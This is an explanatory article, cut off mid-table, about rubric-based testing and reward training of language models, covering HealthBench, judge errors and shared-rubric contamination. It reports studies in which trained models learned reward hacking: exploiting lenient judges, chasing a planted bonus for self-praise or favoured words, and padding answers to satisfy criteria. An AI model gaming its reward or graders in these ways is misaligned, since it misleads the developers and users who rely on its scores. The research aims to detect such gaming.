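# Shared rubrics in training and testing language models, and preference judging as an independent check

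## Rubrics as test scores and as training rewards

A rubric lists what to look for in a piece of work and how much each item counts toward the score. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the idea to education. Researchers who build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have adopted rubrics because much of what people ask a chatbot has no single correct answer. A program can't check medical advice the way it checks a sum, but a second language model can check whether the advice meets a rubric item, such as mentioning an ambulance.

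Developers use rubrics to test language models and, increasingly, to train them by rewarding answers that score well. When developers use similar rubrics for both, a higher test score may mean that the model gives better answers, or only that it has learned to fit the criteria and the grader. One way to find out is to ask a reader which of two answers is better, without providing the rubric or saying which model wrote each answer.

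### From criteria to a score

A rubric is usually written for one prompt, the question or request that the model has to answer. It lists criteria, each a statement that is either true or false of an answer. Each criterion has a weight, positive for things a good answer should do and negative for things it should avoid. A human expert could mark the answers, but a large test needs tens of thousands of marks for every model, so a language model, called the judge (or "verifier" in some papers), usually does it.

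*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions given to its judges. The judge receives the prompt, the answer and the numbered criteria, and for each criterion it returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them, unless the parts are only examples. An answer that mentions only LED bulbs still meets a criterion that asks for ways to save electricity "such as" LED bulbs and lower thermostat settings. Negative criteria are easy to mark the wrong way round, and the instructions give two examples of how to mark them. The judge marks whether the bad thing is present, not whether the answer is good, so a concise answer gets "false" on the criterion "is overly verbose".

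Aggregation is the rule that turns these marks into one number. Mahmoud and colleagues give it in this form:

R = (sum of w·g over positive criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria) / (sum of |w| over all criteria)

Here w is a criterion's weight, |w| is its absolute value, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. An answer earns |w| when it meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one. Dividing by the total keeps R between 0 and 1.

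In an invented example, someone writes to a chatbot about sudden chest pain, the rubric has four criteria, and the model produces four different answers.

| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency care | +5 | holds | – | holds | – |
| Names the warning signs | +3 | – | holds | holds | – |
| Adds a disclaimer | +2 | – | holds | holds | – |
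| Recommends a needless test | −4 | – | – | – | – |
| R | | 9/14 | 9/14 | 14/14 | 4/14 |

Answer A tells the person to call an ambulance and little else. It gets 5 points for that and 4 for not recommending the test, for a total of 9 out of 14, or about 0.64. Answer B lists the warning signs and closes with a disclaimer but never tells the person to get help, and it also gets 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. The two answers score the same because points from small criteria can add up to make up for missing a large one. Answer D contains nothing useful but still gets 4/14 for not recommending the test.

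### HealthBench, a test made of rubrics

The most prominent test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user's message, and the model under test has to write the next reply. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the physicians contributed over 11 months, which gives some idea of how much work human-written rubrics take.

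Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. An answer earns 10 points for saying to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving specific dosing of the clotting factor. It loses 10 if it fails to send the user to emergency help. Their example answer mentions fluids but misses the rest, so it earns 7 and loses 10.

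Unlike the formula above, HealthBench divides by the total of the positive weights alone, here 25, and subtracts the weight of any negative criterion that holds. The haemophilia answer therefore scores −3/25, or −0.12, where the earlier formula would give it 7/35, or 0.20. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), HealthBench then averages over all conversations and clips the average to the range from 0 to 1, so a single conversation can have a negative score. The two rules rank answers to any one prompt identically. If P is the total of the positive weights, N the total size of the negative ones and H the HealthBench score before clipping, then R = (P·H + N)/(P + N), which rises whenever H rises. But the two rules have different zero points, and Answer D from the invented example would get 0 from HealthBench.

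The standard judge for HealthBench is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which marks each criterion in a separate call. Mahmoud and colleagues put the whole rubric into one call, as does *Rubric Dropout* (2026). The choice seems to matter little, since on a medical sample, separate marking changed the judges' agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. Researchers can also check a judge against physicians' grades. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes a HealthBench file with 60,896 of these grades, which cover 29,511 model answers on 34 criteria shared by many conversations.

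Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *HealthBench-Psych* that AI companies now report HealthBench results when they release models. The researchers ran 20 models on the benchmark's 610 mental-health conversations. The top five models, from four companies, scored between 0.61 and 0.63, too close to rank, while the old GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18. Flathers and colleagues caution that the scores measure how well answers fit the rubrics on a fixed set of conversations and are not evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental-health support.

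### From test to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a reward based on how good it is, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. This has worked very well for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the result with a known solution or run the code. For open-ended questions, developers have relied on reward models, networks trained on people's choices between answers. A reward model outputs a single number without reasons, and it tends to give too much weight to surface features such as length and formatting.

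In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics as training rewards. They collected about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. GPT-4o, rather than physicians, wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both working from reference answers. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric gives 5 points for applying the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

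In training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced such point values with four weighted labels: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9). They phrased the pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that meeting one earned points. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one version, the judge marked every criterion and a formula added up the marks. In the other, called implicit aggregation, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single grade from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall, but a single grade doesn't show how much each criterion contributed.

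Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, was used to update the model from the rewards. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and reinforces those above the group's average while discouraging those below it. *RM-R1* (2025) explains that using this average as the baseline removes the need for an additional network to predict how good an answer should be. GRPO weights each answer by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

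If the four chest-pain answers are treated as a group, their mean score is 9/14. Answer C gets an advantage of about +1.4, answer D gets about −1.4, and A and B get zero. A model trained on this group would learn to do everything on the list, but it would not learn whether calling an ambulance matters more than a disclaimer with some warning signs. If all the answers in a group get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) tries to fix this problem.

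Gunjal and colleagues compared their method with training on a judge's 1-to-10 rating given without a rubric. The best rubric version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench in relative terms, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. The HealthBench figure needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and that test. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so a model can hardly raise its score by pleasing a judge, and the gain there is modest but real. The two tests cover different subjects, so the difference between 31% and 7% does not measure the judge's influence.

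*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger collection of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat. Several models draft criteria for each prompt while referring to a sample answer, and their drafts are then merged. A model then compares two very good answers and adds stricter criteria so that the rubric can distinguish between strong answers. Medical and writing prompts have more than 30 criteria on average.

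Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B on answers that scored well on these rubrics and then used the rubric score as a reward (with DAPO, a relative of GRPO). The model's HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, which is surprisingly high for a model with 14 billion parameters and exceeds the 67.2 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5. The version they trained for science scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-5 scored 85.7. A small model might be good at talking about health and weak at graduate-level physics, so the contrast proves nothing by itself, but it is a reason to check the 69.3 independently.

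### Asking which answer is better

For a second opinion, a person or a judge model can compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, rather than marking one answer against a list. Mahmoud and colleagues set up such a judge, which is not given the rubric. It reads the question and the two answers in both orders, rates each answer for completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and then gives each an overall grade from 1 to 7, which need not be the average of the other ratings.

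Someone comparing answers A and B from the hypothetical example can prefer the one that advises calling an ambulance. They can also object to flaws the rubric's author didn't think to list, such as a made-up reference or three paragraphs of padding.

The drawback is that researchers adopted rubrics partly because judging without them had given disappointing results. *The Rules of the Game* describes judge models without explicit criteria as often unreliable and inconsistent. Gunjal and colleagues found some evidence for this. They took answers that practitioners had approved, made worse versions through controlled edits, and asked judges of various sizes to grade both. Judges of every size picked out the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smaller ones gained most. The test is somewhat artificial, because real pairs of answers differ in messier ways. Still, a comparison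 made without a rubric has errors of its own, so it isn't necessarily right when it disagrees with a rubric score.

### New prompts, old standard

Readers who follow AI benchmarks will be more familiar with contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: web crawls pick up the benchmark's own files or blog posts that discuss the questions, collections of training examples contain near copies, and some developers include the test items on purpose.

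Benchmark contamination is common. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large web corpus and found contamination in 27.7% of the entries of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Contamination can also raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of one model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, while the clean copy averaged 42.5%.

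The remedy is to find the leaked questions or write new ones. Rewording the questions also helps, since a model that does much better on the original wording than on a paraphrase has probably seen the original. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) made this comparison on 47 public models and found that contamination raised scores, but mostly by similar amounts, so the ranking seldom changed.

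Training and test can share a rubric even when no test question has leaked. Suppose a developer trains on one set of medical prompts and tests on another, with no prompt in both. A search for duplicates finds nothing, and rewording the test prompts makes no difference, because neither wording was in the training data. But training and test still share the criteria, the judge, or the rule that adds up the marks. The reassuring conclusion about rankings does not carry over either, because when researchers compare a rubric-trained model with its base model, only the first has been trained for this kind of marking.

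Gunjal and colleagues ran an experiment with this structure. They trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. A model trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8% on the test, while a model trained on a judge's rating alone scored 23.9%. A model trained with rubrics that a language model wrote with access to a reference answer scored 35.9%. The training and test conversations didn't overlap, but the human-written training rubrics came from the same physicians' project as the test rubrics, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the 11-point difference is better medical advice.

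## What training and test can share, and why new prompts do not remove it

Training and test can share a source of criteria, as in Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment. They can also share the judge, the aggregation rule, and the score the developer uses to choose which version of the model to report. New prompts affect each of these differently.

### Criteria, judge, aggregation and checkpoint

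Sometimes training and test share the same criterion. *Rubric Dropout* notes that generic items such as "well-organized" recur across many training prompts, and a model can satisfy that item on all of them by opening each answer with a bulleted summary. Similarly, a developer who splits HealthBench by conversation can put one of its shared criteria in both the training and test sets. New prompts do not remove this overlap, because their answers are still graded on the same criterion.

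More often the criteria are new but of the same kind, because the same people or the same language model wrote them. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) shows a prompt from the RubricHub collection that asks which disease a long-term lack of vitamin B1 causes. The answer is beriberi, but the rubric has 23 criteria with weights between 3 and 10, and the one for naming the disease carries less than an eighth of the points. A model trained on thousands of such rubrics can learn to answer a one-line question with a long explanation. In the paper's RubricHub data, every criterion also has a positive weight, so extra material loses no points unless a criterion rewards leaving it out.

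New prompts make some difference in this case. The model can't have memorized the facts listed in the new criteria, so it has to anticipate what the same author would want to see. That may take medical knowledge, or only familiarity with the author's habits, and either could produce the same score.

The judge makes the same kinds of error on every prompt. If it gives credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covers only one part, a model can learn to cover only one part, and this will work just as well on new prompts. Testing with a different judge helps only to the extent that it makes different errors. Rezaei and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini and tested with the much stronger GPT-5.4, but OpenAI made both models and both received the same instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues used reference judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes shared errors less likely.

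Combining criteria into one score can favour poor answers even when the criteria are sensible and the judge is accurate. In a weighted sum, making a criterion more likely to be met raises the expected score by the increase in probability times the criterion's share of the total weight, whatever else the answer contains. The weights in the chest-pain rubric add up to 14. Suppose a model adds a disclaimer (weight 2) to 10% of its answers and could easily do so in 90%. Suppose also that, with much more training, it could urge emergency care (weight 5) in 70% of its answers instead of 50%. The extra disclaimers would raise the expected score by 0.8 × 2/14, or about 0.11, and the better emergency advice would raise it by 0.2 × 5/14, or about 0.07, so training will probably increase the disclaimers first.

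*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this weakness of weighted sums without any training. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward. Naming a concrete item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The researchers then grouped the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. Meeting an easy criterion then adds little unless the answer is likely to meet the hard ones too, and naming an item without discussing it lowered the score by 0.3 points. A test that adds up marks the way the training reward did will favour the same easy additions on any set of prompts.

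Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and often report the best one. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on prompts from AdvancedIF, an instruction-following benchmark with criteria from experts. They used 321 prompts for training and 81 for testing, and tested the model every five steps. Its score started at 0.756, reached 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. They report the step 25 checkpoint, and disclose that they chose it using the same 81 prompts and that their p-value of 0.032 does not account for this choice.

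Luck could account for part of the 0.039 gain. The reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 on that gain. As a rough estimate, if ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, or 0.026. The actual overestimate is probably smaller, because tests on the same 81 prompts share part of their error and every checkpoint from step 15 to step 35 scored above the starting model, but it still isn't negligible compared with the gain.

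Testing the chosen checkpoint once on fresh prompts removes this luck, but the developer has still chosen the checkpoint that the judge scores highest. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score peaked at or very near the last checkpoint. In the two runs with a weak training judge, the reference judges' score peaked in the middle of training. A developer who chooses by the weak judge's score will therefore pick a checkpoint that the reference judges score lower than an earlier one. This can happen even on prompts the model has never seen.

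### Splitting a gain into three parts

A little algebra shows where each kind of overlap enters the test score. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100 and that a point means the same amount on every scale. S is the score from the training judge, S* is the score that an accurate judge would give on the same rubric, and Q is the quality that users actually want. For any model,

S = Q + (S* − Q) + (S − S*)

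because the extra terms cancel. If Δ stands for the trained model's value minus the base model's, then

ΔS = ΔQ + Δ(S* − Q) + Δ(S − S*)

S* − Q is the rubric error, the amount by which an accurately marked rubric overstates or understates quality. It includes errors in both the criteria and the aggregation, since S* uses the same formula as S. S − S* is the judge error. The numbers below are invented.

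| | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, training judge's score | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| S*, accurate judge's score | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Q, quality wanted | 45 | 48 | +3 |
| Rubric error, S* − Q | −5 | +4 | +9 |
| Judge error, S − S* | +10 | +18 | +8 |

The developer sees a gain of 20 points, but users get 3. The other 17 points come from growth in rubric error (9) and judge error (8). An accurate judge using the same rubric would have found a gain of 12.

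An answer shown in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* illustrates rubric error. It tells the user to call 911, but only after 2,165 characters. If a criterion requires only that the answer give this advice, an accurate judge must mark it as met, even though someone in an emergency may never read that far.

The judge in the example was 10 points too generous to the base model. If it had been 10 points too generous to the trained model too, the error would have cancelled, and the measured gain would have been the 12 points that an accurate judge finds. *Rubric Dropout* uses this reasoning to interpret training curves. A fixed bias moves a judge's whole curve up or down by a constant, so it can't explain why one judge's score keeps rising while a stronger judge's score falls. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge's errors might also change as the model changes, so it examines which criteria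 the training judge wrongly accepts.

A judge's bias is fixed only if it adds the same number of points to both models' scores. A judge can have the same habit throughout without meeting this condition. Suppose a judge adds one undeserved point for every hundred words. If training makes answers 800 words longer, the judge's error grows by 8 points. Reinforcement learning favours such changes because they raise the reward.

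The same effect distorts comparisons with other developers' models. A rival model might improve on the base model by another method, without training on this rubric or with this judge. If its quality is 51 and its errors are the same as the base model's, it scores 51 − 5 + 10 = 56. The rubric-trained model scores 70, which is 14 points higher, although its quality is 48, which is 3 points lower.

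Shared-rubric contamination may not account for all of the 17 points. A model that learned to write longer answers from some other source would also score too high with a judge that overrates length. Contamination is only the increase in error caused by what training and test share, and measuring it requires a comparison with a model trained on a different standard.

Researchers can't observe S* or Q directly. Mahmoud and colleagues approximate S* with their three reference judges, who mark the same answers with the same rubric and formula, so any difference from the training judge's score must come from the marking. For Q, they ask judges to assess the answers without the rubric. The resulting win rate can show whether quality rose or fell, but a win rate of 60% can't be converted into a gain in points. Researchers can therefore estimate the judge error in points, but they often learn only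 the direction of ΔQ.

### Answering with the rubric in view

Rezaei and colleagues tested how far a score can rise just because a model knows what the judge will mark. They gave four models medical questions from RubricHub, once alone and once followed by the question's rubric, which they introduced as hidden evaluation criteria. They told the models to cover the criteria naturally without mentioning them. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 33 on the questions alone and 78 with the rubrics. The other three models gained between 43 and 46 points. On science questions, all four gained between 31 and 35.

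The same judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded both sets of answers to the same 4,000 prompts. Nobody trained the models between the two conditions, so Qwen-2.5-7B was no better at medicine when it scored 78 than when it scored 33. It could produce much of what the rubric required, but left it out when nothing indicated that it would be checked. A low rubric score can therefore mean that a model failed to predict what to include, and a comparison between two models can depend on which one predicts this better.

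The 45 points reflect both useful information in the rubric and knowledge of how answers are marked. The experiment can't separate the two, so it doesn't show whether the higher-scoring answers were better or worse. A medical rubric often contains part of the answer, so a model that reads it can write a more accurate one. For example, one RubricHub rubric for thyrotoxic periodic paralysis, a disorder that causes attacks of muscle weakness, has 30 criteria, and the first defines the condition. The model can also tailor its answer to the criteria. An excerpt from Qwen3-4B's reasoning on this question goes through the criteria by number and includes reminders to use exact phrases from them.

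These figures also don't estimate how much contamination a normal test contains. In a normal test, the model doesn't see the rubric, so it can benefit only from what is predictable about it. Rezaei and colleagues tried to teach the model that predictable part. They trained a copy of the model that sees only the question to match the next-word predictions of a frozen copy that also sees the rubric. No judge takes part in this training. On 300 held-out RubricHub prompts, with the stricter GPT-5.4 as judge, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 25.1 to 37.0. Ordinary rubric training, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, reached 35.5. On average, the four models recovered about a fifth of the gain from seeing the rubrics in medicine and about a ninth in science. Removing the judge from training removes one kind of overlap, but the model still learns from the criteria, and that was enough to produce about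 the same gain as ordinary rubric training.

An audit of the model's answers before and after training with this method gave mixed results. GPT-5.4 extracted the factual claims from answers to 300 HealthBench prompts and checked them against its own knowledge. Answers contained an average of 16 claims before training and 26 after, and the share that were false rose from 31% to 35%. The average answer therefore had about 17 correct claims, up from 11, and 9 false ones, up from 5. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false medical claim does, which claim counts don't measure. The audit is supporting evidence at best, because it relies on a single model's knowledge.

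Mahmoud and colleagues use a related measurement to decide when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As the two probabilities come closer, the model is writing more as it would with the rubric in its prompt. In all four runs, this measure followed the reference judges' score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The measure can be used to choose a checkpoint without using the training judge, but it can't detect an error in the rubric because it measures closeness to the rubric.

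### What published designs share

The table covers four papers that combine these layers in different ways. Two appear twice because each includes more than one relevant design.

| Design and test | Shared by training and test | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues: training on GPT-4o's medical rubrics, test on HealthBench | Judge | Source of the criteria; in the best version, also the aggregation |
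| Gunjal and colleagues: training on 3,500 HealthBench conversations with human-written rubrics, test on 1,000 others | Source of the criteria; judge | Prompts; aggregation |
| Rezaei and colleagues: ordinary rubric training, test on held-out RubricHub prompts | Source of the criteria; judge's instructions; aggregation; checkpoint chosen by the reported score | Prompts; judge model |
| Rezaei and colleagues: training without a judge, same test | Source of the criteria; checkpoint chosen by the reported score | Prompts; no judge or aggregation in training |
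| Rao and Callison-Burch: AdvancedIF, split into training and test prompts | Source of the criteria; judge; aggregation; checkpoint chosen by the reported score | Prompts |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*: weighted-sum baseline trained on RubricHub, test on HealthBench | Weighted sum | Source of the criteria; judge |

Rao and Callison-Burch's design has the most overlap between training and test, since only the prompts are new. They present it as a demonstration of their software, and when they had another judge mark newly generated answers, the gain was smaller and statistically inconclusive. The weighted-sum baseline is tested more independently, since Doubao-mini is the training judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the test judge, and the criteria come from different sources. Even so, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats the baseline's HealthBench score as the kind of score that training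 raises. The training and test rubrics are both lists of criteria for a particular prompt, scored by a weighted sum.

Rezaei and colleagues also tested their models on HealthBench, using criteria written by physicians. They had already chosen the checkpoint using RubricHub, so the HealthBench score wasn't inflated by picking the best of several results. Qwen-2.5-7B still gained 9.4 points with ordinary rubric training and 6.6 with the method that uses no judge, so at least part of what it learned carries over to criteria from another source.

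Rezaei and colleagues test science with ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, ResearchQA is also one of the sources of the RubricHub prompts, so it is not fully independent of the training data. For that reason, *Rubric Dropout* reports ResearchQA results only for the 368 validation prompts that were absent from its training data. Rezaei and colleagues removed no duplicates beyond those already removed from the RubricHub release, so some of their 300 test questions may have been in training, which would be ordinary contamination.

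### If the rubric is what users want

There is a reasonable case for testing a model on the standard it trained on. Machine-learning researchers do this routinely, and they don't call it contamination when a spam filter trained on one set of e-mails does well on another set from the same inboxes. If physicians have written down what a good reply to a patient contains, a model that has learned to supply that content has learned something useful. On this view, the 11 points in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment are what the training was meant to produce.

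In terms of the algebra above, the argument is that the rubric error stays constant, so any gain an accurate judge would find is a gain in quality. How plausible this is depends on the rubric. AdvancedIF tests whether a model follows the instructions in a prompt, so a model that meets more of the criteria is mostly doing more of what the user asked. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested their trained model on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions. The pass rate held steady or rose for eight of nine types of instruction, which is encouraging, though the overall gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

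The argument is weaker for the person who asked about vitamin B1. They wanted the name of a disease, and a language model chose the other criteria. Some readers will be glad of the extra information and others won't, and the developer can't learn which group is larger by training a model to satisfy the rubric. Human-written rubrics have less of this problem, but a physician who lists what a good answer contains usually imagines an answer from someone trying to help. A model can include every item on the list and still write an answer that no physician would send to a patient.

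Even a perfect rubric would not remove the judge's errors. A model can learn which half-met criteria the judge will accept without learning what users want. A developer can fairly report that a model has learned a particular standard, but a ranking by that standard will favour that model over models that never trained on it.

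## When the same judge marks training and test

Several experiments have measured how much judge error grows when a model trains on the judge's marks.

### How training finds the mistakes

Suppose a criterion worth 5 points requires an answer to tell the user to call an ambulance and not to drive to the hospital. The model writes 16 answers. Two contain both instructions, six contain only the first, and eight contain neither. A careful judge gives the points only to the two complete answers. A lenient judge also gives them to the six partial ones, and if the answers are otherwise equal, GRPO reinforces all eight. Training then reinforces partial advice more often than complete advice because the model produces it more often, and including the second instruction adds no points. This can happen without the model detecting that the judge is lenient.

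Random mistakes don't have this effect. If a judge accepts one answer and by chance rejects a nearly identical one, the errors push the model in opposite directions and mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts. A model can only learn to exploit mistakes that the judge repeats whenever an answer has a particular feature. Training moves the model toward answers the judge overrates and away from answers it underrates, so a judge that was fairly accurate on the base model's answers can be much less accurate on the trained model's.

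Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this mechanism by deliberately building a flaw into the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with two judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B. One marked answers against the rubric as usual, and the other added 0.5 to the reward if an answer contained a particular irrelevant feature. Depending on the run, the feature was certain words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed layout. The researchers recorded the ordinary marks separately so they could see when the reward diverged from them.

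In six of the eight runs, the model found the flaw, and the reward kept rising while the ordinary marks stalled or fell. The researchers suspect that in the other two the feature was too rare for the model to discover. The timing seems to depend on whether the feature already tends to occur in good answers. On instruction-following prompts, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones early in training (an odds ratio of 1.09), and the model started exploiting them around step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers (0.53), and the model didn't start exploiting it until step 478. The fixed layout was between the two in both odds ratio and timing. Six runs are weak evidence for a correlation, but the explanation is plausible: training on good answers also reinforces whatever comes with them, including the feature that earns the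 bonus.

Without the flaw, training on health conversations raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for certain words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers in pairs, didn't always fall. The model that learned self-praise on instruction-following prompts scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the one trained without the flaw, possibly because the Arena-Hard judge favors the same style.

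### A weak judge and a strong one

A bonus for a single feature is a much cruder flaw than those of ordinary judges, which have many small flaws that nobody has listed. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore measured judge error by comparing the training judge with better reference judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of medical or science prompts and a weak or strong training judge. The medical runs used 12,519 prompts and the science runs 19,806, all with RubricHub rubrics and otherwise identical settings. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs substantially more to run. They used the reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, only for evaluation.

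The researchers had picked the two training judges by testing candidates on the base model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject. The table compares their marks with the majority vote of the reference judges.

| Training judge | Subject | Agrees with the majority | Accepts what the majority rejects | Rejects what the majority accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
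| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o-mini is a defensible choice of judge. Gunjal and colleagues also used it, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did worse, wrongly accepting 37.1% of the medical criteria. But most of GPT-4o-mini's errors favour the model being graded, especially in science, and those are the errors that training can exploit.

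### The exploitation rate

To see what a model is learning from its judge, Mahmoud and colleagues compare checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

exploitation rate = (sum of w over newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject) / (sum of w over all newly credited criteria)

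In the invented example below, one prompt has five criteria.

| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Reference judges who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency care | 5 | rejects | accepts | 3 of 3 |
| Advises chewing an aspirin unless allergic | 4 | rejects | accepts | 0 of 3 |
| Says not to drive, and why | 3 | rejects | accepts | 1 of 3 |
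| Names the warning signs | 3 | accepts | accepts | 0 of 3 |
| Adds a disclaimer | 2 | rejects | rejects | 0 of 3 |

The first three criteria are newly credited, and their weights add up to 12. The aspirin criterion is the only one of them that all three reference judges reject, so the rate is 4/12, or 33%. The warning signs don't count because the training judge's mistake about them isn't new. The advice about driving doesn't count against the training judge because one reference judge accepts it. If rejection by a majority were enough, the rate would be 7/12, or 58%. Mahmoud and colleagues chose the stricter rule to get a cautious estimate. They pool the weights over 300 test prompts in each subject.

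With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

An inaccurate judge produces high starting values even if the model has learned nothing from the judge's errors. The reference judges scored the base model at about 0.25 on the medical prompts, so an average answer might meet 25 of every 100 criteria. GPT-4o-mini would wrongly reject about 7 of those and wrongly accept about 10 others. It would then credit 28 criteria, and 10 of those, or 36%, would be wrong. That is close to the 39% observed at the first checkpoint. The same estimate for science gives 44%, well below the observed 63%, perhaps because marks that have just changed are more often borderline.

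For GPT-OSS-120B, this estimate is 18% in medicine and 17% in science. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. In medicine, at least, the rate is about what the judge's ordinary errors would produce, so it is weak evidence that the model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. The evidence that it learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini is much stronger, because the rate for that judge rose by 26 percentage points in medicine and 12 in science.

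The 65% rate is the share of false credit among credit that is new since the previous checkpoint, not in the model's whole score. A model that has stopped improving will earn little genuine new credit. According to the reference judges, the weak medical run improved from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 at step 450. In science, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved the model in both subjects, but GPT-4o-mini's marks kept rising after the real gains had stopped.

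HealthBench provides a check with different criteria and a different judge. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical runs on 1,000 of its conversations, with GPT-4.1 marking the answers. The base model scored 0.214. The run with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The run with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and held roughly steady, ending at 0.316. The paper reports that the weak-judge run lost 25% of its gain, but the scores it lists give 19%. Either way, the decline is modest, and the run's final checkpoint is still clearly better than the base model.

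The researchers did each of the four runs only once, so luck in training could account for some of the differences. They later repeated the weak medical run with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These earned higher scores from the reference judges, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. A more capable model trained with GPT-4o-mini seems to exploit it about as much as a small one.

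### Three kinds of judge error

From the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit that all three reference judges rejected. GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations for each case and wrote a sentence about what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into categories. The published examples leave out all medical and scientific content, so the examples in this table are invented.

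| Kind of error | Share of cases | Criterion (invented) | Text that the judge accepts (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells the user to call an ambulance and not to drive | "Call an ambulance now." |
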